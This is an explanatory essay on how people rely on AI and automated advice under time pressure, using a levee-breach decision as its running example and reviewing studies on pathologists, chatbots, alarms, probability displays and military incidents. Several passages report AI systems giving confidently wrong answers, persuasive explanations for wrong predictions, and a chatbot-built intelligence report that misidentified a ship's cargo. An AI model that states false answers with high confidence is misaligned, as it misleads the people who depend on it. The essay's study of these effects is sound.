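Suppose a patrol has just reported muddy seepage, and the levee's operator puts the chance of a breach at 80 percent. The screen shows 49 percent, and the operator settles on 65. The operator has moved 15 of the 31 points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the machine's advice is 0.48. The weight ranges from 0, for ignoring the machine, to 1, for adopting its figure. A high weight makes the operator's final estimate more accurate if the true chance is near 49 percent and less accurate if it is near 80.

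### Ten seconds at the microscope

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

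People gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce this difference, but it is small. At a weight of 0.54, the levee's operator would settle on 63 percent instead of 65, and would move the hospital's patients either way.

The extra reliance did not make the estimates worse overall. Working alone, participants missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they missed by 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. On average, participants who had the AI's help were more accurate under the countdown than those who worked alone with no countdown.

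Averages can hide errors that matter, though. One common genetic test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI's advice moved a participant from the wrong side to the right one. Chance could explain why the first number is larger, but the advice gave no visible benefit at the threshold even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. The operator faces the same problem with the hospital, where a small error near 50 percent can reverse the decision.

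People made this error equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but the evidence is weak because there were few cases and the size of the errors varied widely.

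The rise in reliance is also uncertain, because no group repeated the task without the AI, and people's second estimate for an image will differ from their first even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues' version of the weight counts any change of mind as a response to the advice, even a change in the opposite direction. If a countdown makes people's estimates less steady, the measured weight could rise without anyone trusting the AI more. A second analysis that accounted for direction showed a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48, but unsteady estimates could affect that result too.

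Experience had more effect than time pressure on how much weight people gave the AI. In the researchers' model, people with over 15 years in the field gave it about 0.18 less weight than those with under five.

### Thirty seconds and a chatbot

The pathologists were shown the AI's estimate, but participants in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) got advice only if they asked for it. They worked on seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot on each one. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

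Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. It was common in their first study, which had 359 participants and no time limit. People without the chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71 percent right when the chatbot was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. They opened it on only about half the puzzles, but when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 points, although half of its answers were wrong.

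The second study added a deadline for 228 of its 485 participants, who had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The others had as long as they liked. "Regular users" in the table are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54% | 50% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80% | 67% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 75% | 72% |
| Right answers with no chatbot | 47% | 33% |
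| Regular users' right answers, chatbot right | 80% | 71% |
| Regular users' right answers, chatbot wrong | 20% | 12% |

Here the 30-second deadline made people's answers worse but didn't make them rely more on the machine. If anything, they followed good advice a little less often. This may be partly because asking the chatbot and reading its reply used up some of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted unfinished answers as wrong.

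The same figures show why relying on a machine can be reasonable when time is short. With no time limit, regular users would do better than people without a chatbot as long as the chatbot was right on more than about 44 percent of the puzzles. With 30 seconds, the chatbot would need to be right on only about 35 percent, because people's own answers were much worse. This comparison is rough, since the regular users chose how often to use the chatbot and may have been weaker at the puzzles. An operator who trusts a machine more in a hurry may be recognising that people judge less accurately when rushed.

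### Raising the stakes

Emergencies also put more at stake. In Shaw and Nave's third study, 450 people worked on the same puzzles without a deadline. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often, 92 percent of the time compared with 88, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

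This is the most encouraging of the three results, but it applies poorly to a levee operator. The study combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. The operator has far more at stake than 20 cents, but gets no feedback until the river has gone down. Even with payment and feedback, people given wrong advice were right 46 percent of the time, well below the 64 percent they managed alone.

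When people use AI advice to sort genuine product reviews from spam, payments and time limits can make them use the advice better or worse, depending on the kind of explanation that comes with it.

### Who answers first

Whether people form their own view before seeing the machine's explains much of the disagreement between these results. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers.

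In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer to hurry them through each one. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before answering followed wrong recommendations more than those who answered first, and they were also faster. Without time pressure, this difference did not appear. A likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number or answer one sees and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort and time, so a person in a hurry stops too soon.

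In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under the timer, they behaved in much the same way after it was turned off. An operator who has spent the evening on urgent calls may therefore respond to the levee alarm as if there were less time than there is. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. Only those who didn't rely on it too much did better with the AI than either people or the AI alone. A levee authority could use drills to look for operators who tend to over-rely on the AI.

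The effect of time pressure also depends on when it begins. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the advice. Their reliance on it sometimes rose under time pressure and sometimes fell, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. People who have no time to form a view have little to compare the machine's figure with, while those who have a view but no time to reconsider it may just keep it.

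This helps to explain the results for the pathologists and the puzzle solvers. The pathologists saw the AI's figure as they worked, and their own earlier estimates were two weeks old. Moving towards the figure took no extra time or effort. The puzzle solvers had to spend time to get advice, and most of those who asked for it followed it even without a deadline, so a deadline couldn't increase their reliance much.

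### Ten minutes to write a recommendation

Answering before consulting the machine has a drawback, which can outweigh the benefit when the deadline is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering to deal with the problem if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of mixed quality and write an essay explaining whether to accept. Some had no chatbot. The others could use one that had access to the documents, either for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout.

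The essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, invented facts and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, but with 30 minutes the order reversed. The reversal is statistically reliable overall, but most of the differences between individual groups are not. At 10 minutes, the only reliable differences are between the people who got the chatbot last and the two groups who had it from the start. The study therefore shows that near the end is a bad time to receive a chatbot when time is short, when 38 percent of the hurried participants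 couldn't use it effectively. It doesn't establish that hurried people do better with a chatbot than without one.

When people had 30 minutes, early help from the chatbot seems to have stopped them from thinking further. Those who had it throughout remembered the main idea of about two documents, while those without it remembered three. People who got it in the last third of the time wrote as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Several had argued only against the offer until the chatbot raised points in its favour, which they then added.

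Zhi and colleagues measured how well people reasoned, not whether they decided correctly, because the town's choice had no correct answer. But their participants had 10 minutes, the same as the operator. In the worst condition, people worked alone for nearly seven of those minutes before they could ask anything. Writing down "80 percent" before looking at the screen takes five seconds, so an operator can form their own view without losing that much time.

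### Alerts for cardiac arrest

The best test of machine advice in a real emergency service comes from Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it quickly so that a bystander can start chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, used a program to monitor the calls. Each time it classified a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

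The program flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests, and those who didn't recognised 90.5 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the true effect could range from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

This happened even though the program alone recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers alone. One reason is that dispatchers would have recognised most of the arrests it flagged anyway, so the alerts could have helped with fewer than one arrest in ten at best. Another is that only about one alert in eight was right, which gave a dispatcher talking to a frightened caller good reason not to respond to every alert immediately.

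Evidence on how ambulance crews would use such systems is still mostly opinion. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians. The clinicians worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context of a scene and get in the way of their work, and they raised legal and privacy concerns. They also saw possible benefits, such as better triage and training. The interviews record what clinicians expect to do, but they might act differently with a patient in front of them.

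Hou and colleagues also describe an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out the steps of a well-practised checklist, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. At the levee, an operator under stress could probably still follow a practised evacuation procedure, but would be more likely to forget to tell the engineer about the gauge that a contractor moved last week.

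### Iran Air 655

People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew believed they were facing an attacking fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that its combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The aircraft had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian identification code. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data to fit what they already believed.

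The main screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to work it out by comparing successive altitude readings. A person under pressure can miss a simple trend this way even when the data are correct. A better display might have helped, but a more accurate radar would not have prevented the mistake.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the friendly aircraft as threats. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of how people rely on automation, attributes the errors mainly to unwarranted trust in the system's classification, which the crews' training had encouraged by putting too little emphasis on checking it independently.

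The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews each needed to check a specific fact once more before firing. For the levee's operator, the equivalent is checking whether the water is actually rising. It wouldn't have helped to tell the *Vincennes* crew to trust the machine less, and telling the Patriot crews to trust it more would have done harm.

### When most alarms are false

An operator who has answered many false alarms may answer the next one late or not at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a task to do while alarms went off. The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true.

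Responding to alarms only as often as they are true is a poor rule. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a person who can't tell them apart responds to a quarter of them, three in four real emergencies go unanswered. The threshold for evacuating the low-lying streets is 2.5 percent, and each of these alarms has a 25 percent chance of being true, so an operator who can't learn anything more should act on all of them.

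The same effect appears in trained hospital staff. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work. No action was needed for 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Heavier workloads may explain some of the delay, since busy shifts also have more alarms.

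There is evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths among the public too. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places). This is direct evidence for the link between false alarms and obedience that Roulston and Smith had to assume, but the effect is far too small to overturn the case for evacuating the town at 49 percent.

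False alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can judge each alert for themselves because they watch the same aircraft on radar and have often spotted the problem before the alert sounds, whereas the nurse down the corridor can't see the patient and has to rely on the alarm.

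This suggests that the number of false alarms matters less when people can quickly see why an alarm went off. It also means that a levee authority shouldn't simply raise the alarm's threshold until the false alarms stop. With a higher threshold, the system would miss more breaches, and after a long period without alarms, operators may start to take silence as proof of safety. Stein calls the resulting failure to act an error of omission.

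### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

Most of the people in these experiments were volunteers solving puzzles for small payments, and no lives depended on their answers. Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals, but they point out that a countdown on a screen differs from the usual source of time pressure for those professionals, a pile of waiting cases.

According to Stein's review, experts are generally less vulnerable to these errors than novices but far from immune. In controlled studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases, a range that includes the pathologists' 7 percent. When researchers gave junior doctors deliberately false computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent. Airline pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then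 did so in a simulator. People don't reliably predict how they will react to an alert, so what the ambulance crews said in interviews may not match what they would do.

The size of these effects probably depends on skill. Stein describes a large study of clinicians in 13 American states in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held for a mixture of good and bad advice, the AI would have to be right in roughly 72 to 80 percent of cases for clinicians to break even. For Shaw and Nave's hurried puzzle solvers, it had to be right only about 35 percent of the time. People who are good at a task have less to gain from a machine's advice and more to lose, so experiments with volunteers may make the advice look more useful than it would be to a trained crew.

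Training can reduce overreliance, especially when trainers deliberately make the machine fail instead of just warning that it might. People who feel personally accountable for a decision are also less likely to follow bad advice or to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. But in the experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed.

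Experience helps mainly by letting people recognise a situation. Hou and colleagues explain that experienced paramedics decide well under pressure because they have seen many similar patients, so they can quickly pick out the important signs and anticipate what will happen next. A paramedic may see hundreds of people with chest pain and learn each time what was wrong.

The levee's operator has no such history. Someone with twenty years in the job may know every gauge and bend in the river, and may be right to reject the machine's advice on those matters, but has probably never seen a levee breach. The operator is therefore close to a novice at judging whether this one will fail tonight, and the experiments with volunteers may be a better guide to the operator's behaviour than those with pathologists.

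## Does showing people the probability help them decide?

An operator who has never seen a levee breach depends heavily on what the screen shows. The screen could show the same estimate as "49 percent", a range, an amber light or the word "evacuate", with or without an explanation. Researchers who varied the display have found that showing a probability sometimes helps people decide, but even an accurate probability may not change what they do. An explanation can make them follow wrong advice more often.

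### Better calibration, same decisions

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people act differently when a model's probabilities are well calibrated. In their first experiment, each participant saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. After each rating they learned whether it had rained, and then rated their trust in the system. Thirty people saw each of five versions:

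- the raw probabilities from a neural network
- the same probabilities after calibration by isotonic regression
- the calibrated probabilities, corrected for the way people perceive probabilities
- the raw probabilities with the same correction for perception
- a control version, with figures like those in the third version but random outcomes

In the second experiment, 175 people played bank loan officers, 35 for each version. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the system's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then change their rating. They could gain or lose up to 10 cents on each decision.

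Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities only about as closely as the raw ones. The correlation between predictions and ratings was highest when the display combined calibration with the correction for perception. This version's lead over each of the others was statistically reliable, except over the corrected raw probabilities in the loan experiment. People reported the least trust in the control version, and their trust did not differ reliably among the other four.

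The raw figures were only moderately wrong, so people in the first two groups saw similar numbers, and the result doesn't show that calibration is useless. A system that shows 49 percent when the true rate is 5 percent would be a stronger test of whether calibration helps.

A higher correlation doesn't prove that people decided better, either. Someone who follows the cost-loss rule switches from keeping the plan to cancelling it at a single threshold, so their ratings would track the probability less smoothly than those of someone who just grows steadily more worried as it rises.

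### How people perceive 49 percent

The correction comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues use the theory's standard weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the displayed probability, w(p) is the perceived probability, and γ sets the strength of the distortion, where γ = 1 means no distortion. They set γ to 0.71, a value that fits Americans and comes from an international survey.

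For 49 percent, p^γ is 0.603 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.620. They add up to 1.223, which becomes 1.327 when raised to the power 1/0.71. Dividing 0.603 by 1.327 gives 0.454, so people would perceive 49 percent as about 45 percent. A corrected display runs the formula backwards and shows the figure people will perceive as the true estimate.

| Estimate | Perceived, if the display shows the estimate | Figure on a corrected display |
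|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| 49% | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 97% |

The last column solves the formula exactly, while Nizri and colleagues used an approximation.

A corrected display is open to the objection that it shows a figure the system did not calculate. But if people perceive 54.5 percent as 49, showing 54.5 arguably communicates an estimate of 49 percent better. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence.

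The reply fails when an operator compares the figure with a written threshold. At a 5 percent chance of a breach, the expected number of deaths is 2 if people stay in the town and 1 if they evacuate. The corrected display would show 1.6 percent, which is below the 2.5 percent threshold, so an operator who followed the rule would not evacuate. The same would happen at any true chance between 2.5 and about 6.8 percent. At the hospital the correction would cause the opposite error, because any estimate between about 46 and 50 percent would appear as more than 50 percent.

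Operators also pass figures on to other people, and an engineer who receives "54.5 percent" by radio can't tell whether somebody has already corrected it. The formula also describes how much weight an average person gives a probability when choosing, which may differ from what a particular operator believes the probability to be. It is safer to show the real estimate beside the action threshold, so that the operator only has to see which is larger. Nizri and colleagues did not test that display.

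### Confidence figures and wrong advice

Many systems attach a confidence figure to an answer. This figure can help people reject wrong advice only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong.

People respond to an AI's stated certainty even when it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide, for each of eight claims from fact-checking websites, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Participants still used the verdict more often when the certainty was high.

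The display could mislead readers. One verdict was "False, with 31% certainty". The system calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probability was split between "true" and "false", so 31 percent was not the chance that the claim was false. A reader who thought it was would conclude that the claim was probably true.

Confidence figures were no more helpful in a live quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted it.

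*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports more encouraging results from 108 people who made meal choices for managing diabetes. The group that saw the AI's confidence chose more accurately than before, while groups that answered reflective questions from the AI or gave it feedback did not improve reliably. But each group had only 18 people, and an improvement in one group doesn't establish that it did better than the others.

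Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles. Participants who had help saw answers from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probability for every possible answer found the right one 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.2 percent for people who saw a written explanation. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

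People may also fail to use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards how a simple rule would have done on the same puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's highest probability was well above its second highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have got 69.5 percent right, while the people who saw the probabilities got 60.5 percent.

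### Explanations that people can check

Explanations often make people rely more on advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether strangers earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. All saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

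People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, but their accuracy didn't improve. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The model could write a plausible argument for either answer, and participants had little to check it against.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. When Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle, people's accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent. When they added an explanation, accuracy was 49 percent, but people were more confident.

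Logic questions from the American law school admission test produced a very different result. People who read a language model's explanation got 72.5 percent right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer and 47 percent for those who saw its probabilities. Those who read the explanation were also the best at correcting the model's mistakes, though they still missed more than half. This is probably because everything needed to check a logical argument is on the page, so a reader can find the step that doesn't follow.

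Gor and colleagues' tournament supports this. Players gave up a wrong answer 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the type of explanation made no difference to reliance, but participants rated the source documents as more useful than anything else on the screen. At the levee, "pressure at gauge 14 has doubled since midnight" would be more useful than a long explanation of soil mechanics, because the operator can check the gauge.

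Most of these results come from people who could take their time. Nizri, Cohen, Marusich and Chen and their colleagues reported no deadline in their experiments. Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim, but participants averaged about 30 minutes for the whole study, so few can have run out of time. But the players in Gor and colleagues' study faced the pressure of a live match.

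Long explanations would probably be less useful under a deadline. Marusich and colleagues' most persuasive explanations slowed people's answers, even though the timer started only after the full text had appeared.

### How an AI's confidence spreads to people

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict strangers' incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, again with no reported deadline. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds and saw an AI's predictions and confidence in the second. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its displayed confidence averaged 80 percent. Participants working alone were right about 64 percent of the time.

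In the second round, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. In the third, when the AI was no longer available, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been in the first. Their accuracy didn't change. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, but that link disappeared in the later rounds. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse.

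Li and colleagues had no comparison group that went through all three rounds without an AI, so practice may explain part of the change. The change was smaller when people learned after each question whether they had been right.

Answering before seeing the AI's estimate protects people less if they have already seen its confidence on earlier questions. Li and colleagues' participants always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's on that question, but their confidence still shifted because they had seen the AI's on earlier ones. An operator who has spent months with a system that always shows high confidence may write down "80 percent" with more confidence than the muddy seepage justifies.

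### Percentages, frequencies and words

The levee system could replace "49 percent" with "49 of 100 nights like this". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, describes "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and a version with "10%" as equally acceptable, because both specify the group and the period.

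Frequencies have no consistent advantage over percentages in other respects. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, about 15 percent of people worked out the chance of a real threat correctly, whether the problem used frequencies or percentages.

Frequencies can also make a risk seem greater. *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged a patient more dangerous after reading "10 out of 100" than after reading "10%". For a levee, "49 of 100 nights like this" would also suggest a record of 100 such nights, which doesn't exist. If the figure comes from simulations, "49 of 100 runs ended in a breach" is more accurate.

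Words are riskier than either. For a study in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, researchers asked people what chance "likely" stands for. Of those who answered with a frequency, 54 percent put it at 50 percent or less, compared with 18 percent of those who answered with a percentage.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for its own experts, also warns that people interpret words less consistently than numbers. It recommends stating the percentage certainty of whichever outcome is more likely. That may suit a report on food, but at the levee it would turn a 49 percent chance of a breach into "51 percent certain that the levee will hold", even though the operator should evacuate the town at that level of risk.

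The level of risk usually matters more than how it is presented. *Message Delivery Strategy Influences Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity* compared ways of warning people about an infection. Compliance was 58 percent when the warning gave a number, 67 percent when it showed the number on a gauge, and 72 percent with a phrase on the gauge. The level of risk made a larger difference, with compliance rising from 26 percent at a 1 percent risk to 94 percent at a 25 percent risk. More compliance isn't always better, since ignoring a 1 percent risk may be the right choice.

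The time period used to state a risk can also change how serious it seems. The same steady risk would look much less alarming as 11 percent an hour than as 49 percent over six hours. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of weather hazards in aviation, argues that displays should calculate the total risk of meeting a hazard at least once, because people can't be expected to do it in their heads. It cites evidence that even expert aviation staff who know that forecasts are uncertain fail to allow properly for that uncertainty.

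### What a range adds

A range around a probability shows how far the estimate could plausibly move with better data. An estimate of 49 percent with a range of 45 to 53 means that the data are good and the levee is about as likely to fail as to hold that night. If the range is 5 to 95, the data are of little use for telling a sound levee from a failing one.

If the operator must choose at once, and 49 percent is the average of the possibilities, the range doesn't affect the decision, because expected deaths depend only on that average. The expected number of deaths is 3.92 if the hospital's patients stay in place and 4 if they are moved.

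The range matters when there is time for a check. Suppose the true chance is at one end of the range or the other, and a check would show which.

- With a range of 45 to 53, the operator would leave the patients at 45 percent and move them at 53. Expected deaths fall from 3.92 to 3.80, a saving of 0.12.
- With a range of 5 to 95, the operator would leave them at 5 percent and move them at 95. Expected deaths fall to 2.16, a saving of 1.76.

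The wide range makes the same check almost 15 times as valuable. The town has no reason to wait with either range, because even 5 percent is twice the threshold for evacuating.

*Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* cites some studies in which people preferred single figures or distrusted wide ranges, and others that found the reverse. It also cites weather-forecast research suggesting that ranges can help non-experts make better decisions.

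A range can also give false reassurance, because it includes only the uncertainty that someone has quantified. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* distinguishes quantified uncertainty from errors that a modeller can't foresee, such as those from missing data. Because of these errors, a narrow range can fail to include the true probability.

### Graded alarms and plain instructions

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, replaces an on-off signal with three or more levels, each indicating a different probability of danger. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that operators who don't ignore an unreliable on-off alarm may check every alert, which takes time from other work.

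A hypothetical example shows how grading alarms could help. Suppose an on-off alarm sounds 100 times and 25 of the alarms are true. Operators who respond to a random quarter of the alarms will catch about 6 of the 25 real events. Now suppose the system splits the alarms into 75 "warnings", of which 10 percent are true, and 25 "dangers", of which 70 percent are true. If operators respond to 10 percent of the warnings and 70 percent of the dangers, they still respond 25 times but catch 13 real events.

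Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that earlier research found potential benefits in alarms with three levels. More levels give more information, but people may reduce four levels to two by treating the lower pair as "ignore" and the upper pair as "act".

The advantage may also depend on how hard it is to check an alarm. In two studies reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that likelihood alarms had no benefit over on-off alarms when they made checking harder. Participants in this kind of experiment handle alarms alongside another task. This is closer to working in a busy control room than answering an untimed questionnaire is, though nobody's life is at stake.

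For the levee, each warning level should correspond to a decision. Amber could start at 2.5 percent, meaning "evacuate the town", and red at 50 percent, meaning "move the hospital's patients as well". An operator could read the light in a second. But amber would look the same at 3 percent as at 49, so the probability should be shown beside the light.

A plain instruction is faster still, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the probability may hardly worsen people's decisions. People who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as those who also saw its probabilities, on both the visual puzzles and the logic questions. But those tasks had one right answer and no mistake was worse than another, so a probability was less useful than it is in an emergency.

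On this night the levee system would display two instructions, "evacuate the town" and "keep the hospital's patients where they are". They would look equally firm, although only the second depends on the exact probability.

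## What can the operator not see, and what can the machine not see?

An operator who can read the probability behind each instruction still doesn't see what went into it. The levee system processes more readings than anyone could review in ten minutes, and the operator can't tell which ones produced the 49 percent, how old they are or which are missing. This information asymmetry runs both ways, because the operator may also know things about the levee that never reached the system.

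### One figure, three different nights

Suppose the 49 percent is the chance that the river will go over the top. The forecast peak is half a centimetre below the crest, and such forecasts are typically wrong by 20 centimetres. A contractor moved the main gauge last week, and it now reads 20 centimetres too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true chance is 84 percent. If the gauge instead read 20 centimetres too high, the chance would be 15 percent. The screen would show 49 percent in both cases, as it would if the gauge were accurate.

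The town should evacuate in all three cases. But if the true chance is 84 percent, leaving the hospital's patients in place results in an average of 2.7 more deaths than moving them.

Missing data can be harder to notice than wrong data. Many models need a value for every input, so their designers fill gaps with the last reading or an average. If a river gauge fails at 9 p.m., the model may still be using that reading at midnight while the river rises, and the screen will look as if the gauge is working and the water level is steady.

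The information the machine lacks is often ordinary. For example, engineers may have replaced a seam of sand with clay last summer. If nobody updated the survey, the system still treats that stretch as sand, and an operator who drove past the work has better information.

Operators can only make good use of what they know if they also know what information the system has already used. Suppose muddy seepage is four times as likely when a breach is coming as when one isn't. An operator who hears of it from a patrol should raise the system's estimate from 49 percent to about 79 and move the patients. But if the patrol also entered the sighting in a log that feeds the system, the 49 percent already reflects it. Raising the estimate would then count the sighting twice and lead the operator to move patients who should stay where they are.

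### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 2026), Lillis and Cohen describe a report that misled its readers in this way. The report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to it, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of what happened:

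1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to board the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air.
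5. Officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong.

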